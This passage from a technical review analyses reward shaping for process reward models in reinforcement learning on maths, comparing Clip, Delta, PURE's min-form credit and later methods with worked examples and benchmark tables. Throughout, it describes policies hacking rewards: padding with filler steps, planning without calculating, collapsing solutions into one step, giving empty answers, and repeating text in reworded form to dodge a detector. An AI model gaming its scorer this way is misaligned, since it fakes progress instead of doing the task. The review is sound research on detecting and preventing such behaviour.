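This is an inference from one small policy and one ORM. The reward for a correct answer was also five times the ORM's highest score, which might have hidden a useful signal from the ORM. The argument is weaker for PRMs trained on human labels, because their last score rates the last step and not the whole solution. It doesn't apply to tasks without a checkable answer.

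### Rewards for "Step ready" and "Step nothing"

When PPO used raw step scores as rewards, responses grew much longer and contained many more steps. Gao and colleagues show part of one response to a question about the tenth term of a sequence. It opens with "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers", "Establish formula", "Plug numbers into formula" and "Solve". These steps name what a solution would need to do without doing any of it, yet the PRM scored them from 0.98 down to 0.93. Later steps are single words and an emoji. The total return was 146.42. Each step can score at most 1 and a correct answer adds only 5, so the response must have had more than 140 steps.

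Gao and colleagues attribute the failure to the PRM's high scores for unnecessary steps. The scoring scale is also a problem. The PRM correctly gave low scores to two late steps in their sample, 0.12 for "Step ready" and 0.13 for "Step nothing". But scores from 0 to 1 can't be negative, so under sum-form credit even a step that the PRM rates as almost certainly wrong increases the total.

Weighting the outcome reward only increases the number of filler steps a wrong answer needs to outscore a correct one. With a weight of 5, response A in the running example totals 8.5 and C, the padded wrong answer, totals 5.1. Five more filler steps at 0.7 each would bring C to 8.6. The policy can learn to add steps much more easily than to solve harder problems.

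### Why the usual length corrections failed

Gao and colleagues tested which rewards favour padding by comparing the return of a correct solution with the returns of versions padded in three ways. They added nonsense steps such as "Step done." at the end, repeated a step from the middle, or repeated the sentence that states the final answer. Raw step scores gave much higher returns to the versions with nonsense steps or a repeated middle step than to the original.

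They also tried two established remedies for length bias. A length penalty subtracts something for every step. It still gave the padded solutions a higher return in all three tests once there was enough repetition. Suppose the penalty is a constant $c$. A filler step that scores 0.7 then contributes $0.7-c$, so padding pays whenever $c$ is below 0.7. With $c=0.5$, A, B and C total 1.5, 0.3 and 1.1, and C still gets more than B for the same wrong answer. A penalty high enough to stop the filler would take away most of the reward for sound steps that score 0.8 or 0.9. (The text describes a constant penalty, but the formula in the appendix multiplies it by the step's number, which makes later steps cost more.)

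Length normalisation divides each score by the number of steps, so the total becomes the mean. It failed when the final sentence was repeated often enough. An added step raises the mean whenever it scores above the current average, and a restatement of a correct answer probably does. Nonsense steps are less likely to score above the average, which would explain why normalisation worked better against them.

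### Clip: no reward for good steps

Clip subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each step score $s_k$ and removes whatever remains above zero:

$$r_k=\min(s_k-\eta,\ 0)$$

Clip gives a step zero reward if it scores at least $\eta$ and a negative reward if it scores lower. No step can earn a positive reward, so the total can't exceed zero and adding steps can't raise it. Gao and colleagues intended this to focus training on removing errors. In their padding tests, the return under Clip fell as repetition increased.

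With $\eta=0.8$, A has a total of 0. B loses 0.6 for its third step and 0.5 for its fourth, for a total of −1.1. C has the same deductions and loses another 0.1 for each filler step, for a total of −1.5. The order is now correct, with the padded wrong answer last.

The result depends on the threshold $\eta$, whose value Gao and colleagues do not report. At $\eta = 0.5$, the filler steps receive no penalty, so B and C tie at −0.5. At $\eta = 0.95$, even A loses 0.3, and Clip penalizes correct reasoning for its length. A suitable threshold lies between the scores the PRM usually gives to filler and those it usually gives to sound work, but these ranges may overlap.

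Clip also keeps sum-form credit, so each step's return includes the rewards of later steps. The first two steps of B are correct, but each has a return of −1.1, the same as the incorrect step 3. The critic can offset part of this penalty if its value estimates already reflect the likely mistake. Otherwise PPO makes the two correct steps less likely because of the mistake that followed them.

### Delta: subtracting the next step's score

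Delta replaces each score with its difference from the next one and sets the final step's reward to zero, on the grounds that the outcome reward already covers the end of the response:

$$r_k=\begin{cases}s_k-s_{k+1} & k<K-1\\ s_{K-1} & k=K-1\\ 0 & k=K\end{cases}$$

When PPO adds up the rewards from step $k$ onward, every intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. With no discounting, only the first term remains:

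$$G_k=(s_k-s_{k+1})+(s_{k+1}-s_{k+2})+\dots+s_{K-1}+wz=s_k+wz$$

The return from a step is therefore its own score plus the outcome reward, regardless of the scores of later steps. For the last step, it is the outcome reward alone. Delta resembles potential-based shaping, except that shaping subtracts the earlier value from the later one. *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) uses potential-based shaping for its step rewards.

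Gao and colleagues also combined the corrections by clipping the scores and then taking differences. The table shows the return from each step in the three example responses, with $\eta=0.8$ and the outcome reward left out. A correct answer would add 5 to every entry for A.

| Response | Clip | Delta | Clip, then Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| B | −1.1, −1.1, −1.1, −0.5 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0 | 0, 0, −0.6, 0 |
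| C | −1.5, −1.5, −1.5, −0.9, −0.4, −0.3, −0.2, −0.1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.3, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0 | 0, 0, −0.6, −0.5, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1, 0 |

Delta fixes the main fault of sum-form credit. The second step of B keeps its 0.9 even though an error follows it, and the faulty step gets 0.2. When Delta is combined with Clip, only the faulty step in B receives a deduction.

### What Delta optimises

Gao and colleagues prove the formula for the return and attribute Delta's success to the bound on the total process reward. The derivation below, which is not in their paper, points to a different explanation.

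The return from the first step is the total for the whole response, which under Delta is $s_1+wz$. Apart from the KL penalty, the nominal objective is therefore the expected score of the first step plus the outcome reward. All three example responses have the same process total, 0.9. Taken literally, this objective rewards good second and third steps only if they help the policy reach the right answer. PPO nevertheless multiplies the gradient for each step by that step's own score. This update doesn't match the objective because Delta breaks an assumption behind the policy gradient.

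An algorithm can credit a step with only the rewards from that point on because earlier rewards normally cannot depend on it. If $a_k$ is the text of step $k$ and $h_k$ everything before it, then for $i<k$

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_k\mid h_k)\right]=0$$

This holds when $r_i$ is settled before the policy writes $a_k$. Under Delta, the reward for step $k-1$ is $s_{k-1}-s_k$, so it depends on step $k$. For every step from the second to the last but one, the neglected term is

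$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_{k-1}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_k\mid h_k)\right]=-\mathbb{E}\left[s_k\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_k\mid h_k)\right]$$

Restoring it would cancel the $s_k$ in the return, and step scores would train only the first step. Leaving it out gives the update that PPO performs:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K}(s_k+wz)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_k\mid h_k)\right],\qquad\text{with } s_K \text{ set to } 0$$

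Delta credits each step with its own score and ignores all later scores, while the outcome reward still reaches every step. Uesato and colleagues' PRM-RL likewise gave a step no credit for later scores. Removing later scores from a step's credit matters more than bounding the total. If the PRM was trained on completion labels, ignoring later scores loses little foresight, because a step's score already estimates how the rest of the solution will go.

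Delta alone still gives the policy a reason to put off finishing. At any point, the policy can either write its final step, which has no process reward, or first write a filler step with a return of 0.7. If the final answer would be the same, adding the filler step increases the return by 0.7. The padding tests could not detect this incentive because they compared totals. Clipping first removes it, because at $\eta=0.8$ the filler step gets −0.1 and stopping gets 0. Accuracy under Delta alone did not collapse, so the incentive must have been too weak in that run to do much damage.

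The other concerns PPO's $\lambda$, which shrinks the weight of later rewards. Suppose the critic expects the third step of B to score 0.8, and it scores 0.2. The reward for step 2 is then 0.7 instead of the expected 0.1, and a correction of −0.6 arrives only during step 3. At $\lambda=1$, the correction cancels the extra 0.6. At $\lambda=0.95$, almost none of a correction at the end of a 100-token step reaches the last token of step 2, so the tokens just before the error get credit for it. Delta is exact only without discounting and with $\lambda=1$, and Gao and colleagues list neither the discount factor nor $\lambda$ among their training settings.

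### Gains over the outcome reward alone

After five epochs on the small Qwen2 model, greedy accuracy was 30.30% with Clip, 30.68% with Delta and 31.44% with both, compared with 30.58% for the outcome reward alone. Under sampling, Clip was highest at 28.40%, followed by the combination at 28.20%, Delta at 27.96% and the outcome reward alone at 27.05%. All three methods avoided the collapse, which is by far the largest effect in the experiment, but their advantage over the outcome reward alone is much smaller. With 5,000 test problems, the standard error of each greedy figure is about 0.65 points, so the combination's greedy lead of 0.86 points could easily be chance.

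Gao and colleagues then compared the outcome reward with the combined correction on the "Instruct" versions of six models. The table shows their accuracy on MATH.

| Policy | Greedy, outcome reward only | Greedy, with Clip and Delta | Sampling, outcome reward only | Sampling, with Clip and Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 30.58 | 31.44 | 27.05 | 28.20 |
| Qwen2-Math-1.5B | 70.26 | 70.94 | 66.29 | 68.13 |
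| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 76.34 | 76.78 | 74.22 | 74.63 |
| Qwen2-7B | 60.14 | 60.54 | 56.39 | 58.17 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 76.42 | 76.00 | 73.12 | 74.09 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 83.16 | 83.38 | 79.95 | 81.22 |

Greedy accuracy changes by −0.42 to +0.86 points, with a gain of 0.22 for the strongest model. Sampling accuracy improves for all six models, by 0.41 to 1.84 points. This consistency is better evidence than any single gain, although Gao and colleagues report no error bars or repeated runs. On GSM8K, the sampling gains range from 0 to 0.83 points.

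They report that training raised the sampling accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 28.46 points, but the outcome reward alone accounts for 27.19 of those. The untrained model started so low because it tended to produce strange characters when sampled.

Gao and colleagues also measured how often at least one of 16 samples was right. The combined correction changed this rate by −0.18 to +0.44 points, with no change for the smallest model. As in *DeepSeekMath*, the policy mostly became more consistent on problems it could already solve. A reward that only made its output less varied could have the same effect.

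Batch size had a larger effect on greedy accuracy than the corrected step scores did. With the outcome reward alone, sampling eight responses per question instead of one raised the small model's accuracy from 29.12% to 30.58%. For Qwen2-7B, increasing the batch from 1,024 questions to 4,096 added 1.08 points, while the corrected step scores added 0.40. Someone who can check answers exactly but has limited computing power would do better to enlarge the batch before training a PRM.

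### Step inflation after 2024

Independent tests of Clip and Delta are hard to find, but others have run into the failure that prompted them. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a larger policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with a PRM built on human labels and RLOO instead of PPO. Training with sum-form credit collapsed at step 25, with or without some outcome rewards. The small policy and completion labels that Gao and colleagues used were therefore not the cause.

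Bounding the total reward does not by itself prevent step inflation. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) tested a reward that could never exceed 1. It gave a weight of 0.4 to the fraction of steps that the PRM labeled correct and 0.6 to the PRM's assessment of the whole solution. The policy still broke simple operations into more and more sub-steps to raise the fraction, and this reward performed worst of the four tested. With another reward, which divided each step's score by the number of steps, the policy put its entire solution into a single step. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports both padding and extremely short chains of steps from several other studies of mathematical training.

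Clip may encourage the second habit. If B merged its two bad steps into one that scored 0.2, its deduction would shrink from 1.1 to 0.6 even though the reasoning had not changed. Under Delta, a response with a single step gets no process reward. The reward should depend as little as possible on where the policy puts its step breaks, but neither correction guarantees this.

Repetition can also inflate process rewards outside mathematics. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model learned to write critiques, with a process reward for similarity to human ones. Late in training it repeated identical critiques, so the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell. The fix was to instruct the similarity judge to check for repeated arguments first, which corrects the scores themselves instead of bounding their sum.

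The extra steps can be sensible. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent whose process reward encouraged inspection and reflection. With a fixed weight on that reward, the agent kept gathering evidence and often stopped without committing to a result. A threshold like Clip's would do little to prevent this, because a judge would have good reason to score each step highly.

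Later work also shows that the order of clipping and subtraction matters. Gao and colleagues clip the scores and then take differences, so the intermediate terms still cancel. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) clips the differences themselves and acknowledges that this breaks the cancellation. Suppose each difference is clipped to between -0.3 and 0.3. If an agent's measured progress falls by 0.6 in one step and recovers in two steps of 0.3, the agent loses 0.3 and then gains 0.6, which leaves it with a net reward of 0.3 for returning to where it started.

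*Cliff* (2026) sets out two conditions that prevent a policy from gaining by padding its responses. A correct response must always have a higher total advantage than an incorrect one, and an incorrect response must not be able to raise its total by lengthening the part before its first mistake. The second condition limits how much credit that valid part can receive, and in the paper's experiments the limit was so low that the main runs gave it no positive credit. *Cliff* describes this condition as stricter than necessary, because lengthening the valid part is reward hacking only if the added text is padding. The policy should be rewarded for added reasoning that advances the solution, but only the judge of the steps can distinguish such reasoning from padding.

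## PURE: crediting a response by its worst step

Clip and Delta change the step scores before summing them. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng and colleagues replace the sum with a minimum. Their method, PURE (Process sUpervised Reinforcement lEarning), credits a response with its lowest step score and gives no credit for anything after that step. With step scores as the only reward, PURE ran for about 270 training steps before the policy learned to exploit the PRM, while training with a sum of the same scores collapsed at training step 25. Later experiments by other groups suggest that stability depends on the PRM at least as much as on the choice between a minimum and a sum.

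### The lowest score as the objective

The argument for PURE starts from reranking. Rerankers often judge a response by its lowest step score, and PRMs have proved useful in that role, whereas reinforcement learning maximises a sum. Cheng and colleagues propose to train for the goal that reranking already uses:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\min(r_1,\dots,r_n)\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the PRM's score for step $t$ of a response with $n$ steps. Under this objective, the worst step alone determines the value of the response. The steps before it share the blame because they led the policy there, and the steps after it make no difference. With $w$ for the position of the worst step, the return is

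$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & t\le w\\ 0 & t>w\end{cases}$$

For every step up to and including the worst one, this minimum is $r_w$, so all of these steps get the same return.

Lightman and colleagues found almost no difference between the minimum and the product in reranking, so reranking is a weaker argument for the minimum than it seems. A better argument is that the minimum keeps the value of a response within the range of a single step score, however long the response gets. Adding a step can lower that value but never raise it.

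### Turning a sum into a minimum

Existing training code adds up rewards from each step to the end. PURE leaves that code alone and transforms the scores first:

$$r_i^{*}=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

The fraction is a softmax, a set of positive weights that add up to 1, and the minus sign gives the largest weight to the lowest score. Lowering the temperature $T$ concentrates more of the weight on that score. As $T$ approaches zero, the worst step keeps its full score and every other step's score drops to zero, so the ordinary sum equals the min-form return.

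On the scale from −1 to 1, response B has scores of 0.8, 0.8, −0.6 and −0.4. At $T=0.1$, the setting in PURE's main experiments, the faulty third step gets a weight of 0.88, the fourth gets 0.12, and the first two get less than a millionth each. The transformed rewards are about 0, 0, −0.53 and −0.05. The table compares the returns for all three example responses.

| Response | Sum-form | Min-form, exact | Min-form, $T=0.1$ |
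|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0, 2.2, 1.6, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.66, 0.58, 0.15, 0.08 |
| B | 0.6, −0.2, −1.0, −0.4 | −0.6, −0.6, −0.6, 0 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, −0.05 |
| C | 2.2, 1.4, 0.6, 1.2, 1.6, 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 | −0.6, −0.6, −0.6, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, −0.05, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Under sum-form credit, the error in C has a return of 0.6. Under min-form credit it has −0.58, the same as in B, and the filler steps receive no credit.

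However, min-form credit also penalizes correct steps that come before the error. The first two steps of B are correct but get the same −0.58 as the mistake, whereas Clip followed by Delta penalizes only the faulty step. Cheng and colleagues consider penalizing correct steps acceptable because an outcome reward also makes every step of a response less likely when the final answer is wrong. PURE uses the location of the error only to avoid penalizing the steps after it.

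The PURE paper gives an example from a training run. The policy had to rotate a complex number, and it wrote three planning steps followed by six calculation steps, several of them wrong. Summing the scores gives returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82 to the planning steps and negative returns to all six calculation steps, including two that the PRM scored at about 0.9 and 0.7. The update therefore teaches the policy to plan and to avoid calculating. After PURE's transform, all nine returns are negative, and the first incorrect step has the lowest.

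That illustration uses $T=1$, which is far from a true minimum. Lowering the temperature moves the total toward the minimum, while raising it makes the weights more equal and moves the total toward the mean. At $T=1$, response B totals −0.23 and response C totals 0.01, so padding again raises the total.

Cheng and colleagues compared three temperatures on one base model, Qwen2.5-7B, for 230 steps. Average accuracy over five benchmarks was 42.8% at $T=0.01$, 45.6% at $T=0.1$ and 42.8% at $T=1$. The advantage of 0.1 over 0.01 comes mostly from four questions in two small competition sets. The row for 0.1 also looks mislabelled, because it is described as a policy trained on mixed rewards but its five scores are identical to those in the main results for the policy trained on step scores alone.

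### Why the scores need a sign

On the original scale from 0 to 1, the exact min-form returns are 0.8, 0.8, 0 and 0 for A and 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0 for B. The error in B has a higher return than the last two steps of A, which are correct. Subtracting a common baseline does not fix this, because it lowers both returns by the same amount. Min-form credit assigns zero to every step after the worst one, so zero has to be a neutral value. Zero is neutral on the signed scale, and the error in B has a lower return there than the correct steps in A. In the complex-number example, the PRM's scores range from −0.70 to 0.99.

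PURE's baseline makes the sign even more important. For token $t$ of response $i$ in a group of $M$ responses, the advantage is

$$\hat A_{i,t}=\left(R_i-\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{k\ne i}R_k\right)+G_{i,t}-\frac{1}{(M-1)L}\sum_{k\neq i}\sum_{l=1}^{L}G_{k,l}$$

The bracket is ordinary RLOO on the outcome reward $R$. $G_{i,t}$ is the return from the transformed step scores, and $L$ is the maximum response length, 8,192 tokens. Cheng and colleagues say they normalise the last term by this length, but their printed formula has no divisor. Zhang, Shan and colleagues use the same estimator in *Linking Process to Outcome* and include the divisor shown here. With PURE's groups of eight responses, leaving out the divisor would make the baseline 57,344 times too large, so the omission must be a misprint.

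Dividing by the maximum length instead of the actual length keeps the baseline close to zero. If the other responses are 600 tokens long and their tokens have an average return of −0.4, the baseline is about −0.03. The sign of the lowest step score then practically determines whether the update makes a step more or less likely. With scores from 0 to 1, the error in B would have an advantage of almost 0.2, and training would reinforce it.

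### The experiments

Cheng and colleagues trained their own PRM on the human-labelled PRM800K dataset, starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It scored 57.5 on ProcessBench, which tests how well a model finds errors, one point above the previous best they cite. As a reranker choosing among 1,024 responses to each MATH problem, it was right 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote.

The policies started from Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and they trained on about 8,000 of the harder MATH problems. Cheng and colleagues compared three kinds of reward:

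- Process-only training uses the step scores and no answers.
- Outcome-only training uses the outcome reward alone.
- Mixed training uses step scores on every problem and adds the outcome reward on a random tenth of them, about 800.

The table shows percentage accuracy under greedy decoding, averaged over MATH-500 (500 MATH problems), Minerva Math, OlympiadBench and two competition sets, AIME24 and AMC23.

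| Base model | Before training | Process-only | Outcome-only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

Training on step scores alone, without reference answers, worked about as well as training on exact answer checks. This is a harder test of what the scores contain than the one by Gao and colleagues, who only added step scores to an answer check. Runs with step scores reached a given accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% of the training steps that outcome-only training needed, but that figure leaves out the time a 7-billion-parameter PRM takes to score every response.

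With sum-form credit, the process-only and mixed runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B had fallen to an average accuracy of about 30% by step 80, below the untrained model's 39.5%. Min-form credit kept process-only training stable until about step 270. Then the step rewards rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply, as eventually happened in every process-only run.

### Nine competition questions

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mixed training beat outcome-only training by 5.0 points in average accuracy, and 4.5 of those points came from AMC23. Mixed training scored 82.5% on that benchmark and outcome-only training scored 60.0%, a difference of nine questions out of 40. Without AMC23, the averages are 46.0% for mixed, 45.4% for process-only and 45.3% for outcome-only training.

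*Logs of PURE*, the project's published training records, includes repeats of the mixed run with different numbers of known answers. Accuracy on AMC23 varied much more than on the other benchmarks. It was 65.0% with 80 answers, 82.5% with 800 and 72.5% with all 8,000, while the average over the other four benchmarks was 44.1%, 46.0% and 45.6%. AMC23 therefore accounts for most of the peak at 800 answers in the full averages (48.3%, 53.3% and 50.9%), which makes that peak weak evidence that a tenth is the ideal share of answers.

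The choice of checkpoint adds to the uncertainty. Cheng and colleagues saved the policy every 50 steps and report the best checkpoint, so each result for the two Math models is the best of about ten. This favours runs whose accuracy fluctuates and hides the late failure of process-only training, which ends with a useless policy. Without any reference answers, it would be hard to find the good checkpoint, because the reward keeps rising after the policy starts to exploit it.

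The Qwen2.5-7B results are better evidence for mixing. Mixed training beat outcome-only training by 4.0 to 5.2 points on four of the five benchmarks and tied with it on AIME24, so the gain does not depend on one small benchmark. However, there is only one reported result per setting.

### Thinking without solving

Cheng and colleagues describe three ways in which their policies exploited the PRM, each with a different cause.

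Under sum-form credit, the policy learned to plan without calculating. When asked for the value of a sum of three trigonometric terms, it wrote seven steps with headings such as "Combine Results to Compute the Final Value". Each step described an operation without carrying it out, and the response never gave the answer, 12. The PRM had scored planning steps higher than calculations, and summing the scores multiplied that difference by the number of planning steps. Gao and colleagues' policy did much the same in shorter steps.

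Cheng and colleagues add that learning to write what the PRM scores highly is not always harmful. The policy may reason better if the PRM favours checking and backtracking.

### One giant step

Another policy wrote each solution as a single step. In PURE's setup, a blank line marks the end of a step, and this policy stopped writing blank lines. In one example, it had to find the length of a median of a triangle with sides of 34, 34 and 32. It misplaced a corner of the triangle and got $\sqrt{545}$ instead of 30, and the whole solution received one score.

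The cause was a baseline that Cheng and colleagues tried before settling on the one above. It subtracted $b$, the average reward per step in the other responses, from the reward of every step, so a response with $n$ steps lost $nb$ in total. Suppose $b=0.15$ and three responses each have transformed scores that add up to 0.6. A response with eight steps ends up at −0.6, one with four steps at 0 and one with a single step at 0.45. Training then favors the response with the fewest steps, even though their worst steps are equally good.

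Whether the baseline favours fewer or more steps depends on the sign of $b$. When most responses in a group are wrong, the average reward is negative and the baseline favours more steps. As the policy improves, positive averages become more common, so the incentive to use fewer steps grows. In the training records, the number of steps per response gradually fell to one.

PURE's final baseline avoids the problem because it subtracts the same amount from every token's return, regardless of how many steps follow. Rescaling step scores from a 0-to-1 range to a −1-to-1 range before summing them introduces the same kind of bias, because any constant added to each step's score rewards or penalizes length once the scores are summed.

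### Empty answers

In the most common failure of process-only training, the policy answered problems with text containing no mathematics, such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday", or with nothing, and the PRM gave these responses high scores.

Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the PRM scoring each step from only the question and the text so far. A polite sentence at the start of a solution is harmless, and the PRM's score can't account for the solution ending there. They conclude that the failure is inevitable with current PRMs of this kind. They suggest checking some final answers, as in mixed training, or using a PRM that writes out an assessment before it scores.

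Min-form credit contributes to the problem because adding a step can lower the minimum but never raise it. This rewards stopping early, and the safest response is a short one with nothing to criticise. If each step of a real solution had a 5% chance of a low score, independently of the others, a ten-step solution would contain at least one such step about 40% of the time. Sum-form credit has the opposite effect when scores range from 0 to 1, since it rewards padding.

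"Inevitable" is also too strong, because a PRM could receive an end-of-response marker before giving its last score, and it could be trained on solutions that stop too early.

### Correct answers that never stop

Cheng and colleagues saw a different failure when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on a mix of answer-check rewards and doubled step rewards. Up to training step 360, the wrong responses were longer and more repetitive than the correct ones, but this did no damage. At step 361, some responses that the answer check marked correct began to repeat themselves until they hit the length limit. By step 365, the run had collapsed, with sharp drops in accuracy and rewards.

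A script that compares final answers gives such a response the full reward of 1, and RLOO spreads the resulting advantage over all its tokens, including the repetition. Min-form credit does little to counteract this because steps after the worst one have a process return of about zero. The PRM could have given the repeated text low scores, but its training data contained nothing like it.

Cheng and colleagues tried giving these responses a reward of 0 when an automatic measure found too much repetition. The policy then repeated itself in different words, which the measure could not detect, and training still collapsed.

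PPO's clipping could not slow this down, because it limits an update only once the policy differs from the version that generated the responses. PURE makes a single update per batch, so the two are always the same when that update is computed. The KL coefficient was 0.001, a hundredth of the one Gao and colleagues used. These settings also leave the sum-form runs with very little protection.

### Is summation the main cause?

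In the abstract of the NeurIPS version, Cheng and colleagues call sum-form credit the "primary cause" of reward hacking with PRMs. Pan and colleagues repeat this explanation in their survey and write that PURE solves the problem, but the evidence supports a narrower claim.

PURE's comparison tests only one kind of sum, which adds up uncentred scores and subtracts a baseline close to zero, so every step of response C has a positive advantage, including the error. *DeepSeekMath* also sums scores, but its normalisation gives that error an advantage of −3.00. Summing also makes the rewards larger. In the complex-number example, the largest sum-form return is eight times the largest min-form return, and RLOO does not rescale them. Cheng and colleagues tried min-form credit with four ways of computing advantages, including GRPO and a critic, and all worked similarly for the first 150 training steps.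 A matching set of sum-form runs, with centred scores and smaller updates, would have tested their claim much better.

PURE's training records include a result that counts against min-form credit. When all 8,000 problems had answers, sum-form training was stable and averaged 51.2%, while min-form training averaged 50.9%. The choice between the two rules mattered when answers were scarce but made no visible difference when every problem had one.

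In the temperature test, scores lie between −1 and 1, so the largest possible weight at $T=1$ is only about seven times the smallest, and that setting is closer to a mean than to a minimum. That run still ended at 42.8%, above the untrained model's 38.6%. PURE both keeps the total within the range of one score and concentrates blame on the worst step, and the first change may account for much of the stability.

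The strongest counterexample, from Zhang, Shan and colleagues, deliberately sums the step rewards. They train a PRM to predict $h_t$, the probability that a solution goes wrong at step $t$ if every earlier step was right. The reward for the step is $\log(1-h_t)$. The product of all the $1-h_t$ is the probability that the whole solution is right, so the rewards sum to the logarithm of that probability. No reward is ever positive, so extra steps cannot raise the sum.

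They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without checking any answers, and training remained stable. The trained model averaged 48.5% accuracy over six benchmarks, compared with 42.2% for PURE and 36.9% for an ordinary PRM with summed scores. The ordinary PRM led to long, repetitive responses. PURE's lead over the ordinary PRM supports min-form credit, although a difference between the PRMs may explain part of the gap.

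Keeping rewards at or below zero was not enough, however. Zhang, Shan and colleagues also summed the logarithms of an ordinary PRM's scores. This ranks the example responses correctly, with −0.54 for A, −3.02 for B and −4.45 for C, but in training the policy still exploited the rewards, this time by writing very short responses. Using $1-h_t$ without the logarithm also failed. A sum can work with suitable scores, but a rule that ranks three examples correctly can still fail when a policy is optimized against it.

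### The same rule with other PRMs

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, reran PURE's code with two new PRMs and several random seeds. Both PRMs started from the same 14-billion-parameter language model and used the solutions in PRM800K. The supervised PRM learned from the human step labels, and the unsupervised PRM learned from the language model's probabilities. For the unsupervised PRM, the researchers inserted plus and minus marks after the steps of several solutions at once, measured the probability the language model assigned to each arrangement of marks, and trained the PRM to favor the probable ones.

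The table shows accuracy averaged over MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench. "Collapsed" means the policy exploited the PRM too quickly for a meaningful evaluation.

| Base model | Outcome-only | Supervised PRM | Supervised PRM, mixed | Unsupervised PRM | Unsupervised PRM, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7 | collapsed | 47.2 | 48.6 | 48.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6 | collapsed | collapsed | 54.3 | 54.1 |
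| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2 | 45.8 | 46.5 | 47.3 | 47.2 |

With the supervised PRM, process-only training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed in fewer than 50 steps. Cheng and colleagues reached about 270 steps with the same base model, the same credit rule and a PRM trained on the same human labels. Min-form credit is therefore not enough to keep training stable. Adding answers for a tenth of the problems, which Cheng and colleagues recommended to stabilize training, did not prevent the collapse.

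Both Math models trained to the end with the unsupervised PRM and showed no sign of reward hacking, which contradicts the claim that hacking is inevitable when step scores are the only reward. Qwen2.5-7B eventually hacked the reward with both PRMs, so Gadetsky and colleagues evaluated the last checkpoint before that happened. They did the same for the smallest model when it was trained with the supervised PRM.

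Adding rewards for correct answers did not help when the PRM was robust. For all three base models, the unsupervised PRM did marginally better on its own. The benefit Cheng and colleagues found may come mainly from delaying a failure that their PRM was prone to. Their large gain on Qwen2.5-7B did not recur either. On that model, mixed training with the supervised PRM scored half a point below outcome-only training.

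The unsupervised PRM is worse at locating errors than PURE's PRM, averaging about 48 on ProcessBench compared with 57.5. That is hard to reconcile with the expectation that a PRM for training must above all put its low scores on the right steps. Min-form credit may be unusually tolerant of misplaced low scores. All steps up to the worst one get the same return, so if the PRM puts the low score one step too late, one extra step gets that return and nothing else changes. The same mistake would do more harm with sum-form credit or Delta. Gadetsky and colleagues could not fully explain why their PRM was harder to exploit.

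### Detours

Taking the minimum can also penalize a good solution for a false start. Suppose the second step of A were a mistake that scored −0.6, and the third step corrected it. The exact min-form returns would be −0.6, −0.6, 0 and 0. The correction would get no credit, and the update would make the correct first step less likely. An outcome reward could outweigh this penalty, but nine tenths of the problems in PURE's mixed training have no outcome reward.

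Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Step-GRPO*, make this objection to ranking a solution by its weakest step, and they propose a weighted average instead. They limit each step score $p_i$ to between 0 and 1 and add a bonus that shrinks with the step's position. The reward for a response with $n$ steps is

$$R=\frac{1}{n\ln(n+e)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{e^{Q_iQ_j/T}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n}e^{Q_iQ_k/T}}\,p_j,\qquad Q_i=p_i+\frac{1}{\sqrt{i}}$$

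The weights follow the attention mechanism of language models, and $\ln(n+e)$ mildly penalizes length. GRPO then gives every token in the response the same advantage, so this rule aggregates scores without changing how credit is divided within the response.

At $T=0.3$, the setting in the paper, the rewards are 0.467 for A, 0.460 for B and 0.361 for C. The formula gives the most weight to early steps and to steps with high scores, so the error in B hardly lowers its reward. It avoids overweighting detours by almost ignoring them, but it does the same with genuine errors. C scores clearly lower than the others only because of the length penalty. In training, Li and colleagues combined rewards for format, correct answers and step quality in the ratio 1:4:3, and the answer check must have been the main signal separating right responses from wrong ones.

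After training with PURE, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 improved from 28.7% to 36.7% on AIME24, and its average response there shrank from 11,815 tokens to 2,779. The training cost $38. Some of the shortening probably comes from the 4,000-token limit during training, since a response cut off before its answer cannot earn the reward for a correct one.

Li and colleagues also compared their weighting with the minimum, the mean and the maximum on a Qwen model. Their weighting gave the highest accuracy. Responses became shorter late in training with it but grew steadily longer with the other three rules. The built-in length penalty is an obvious explanation for the difference in length. The experiment used the minimum as a single reward for the whole response, without PURE's rule that blame ends at the worst step, so it does not show how PURE handles detours.

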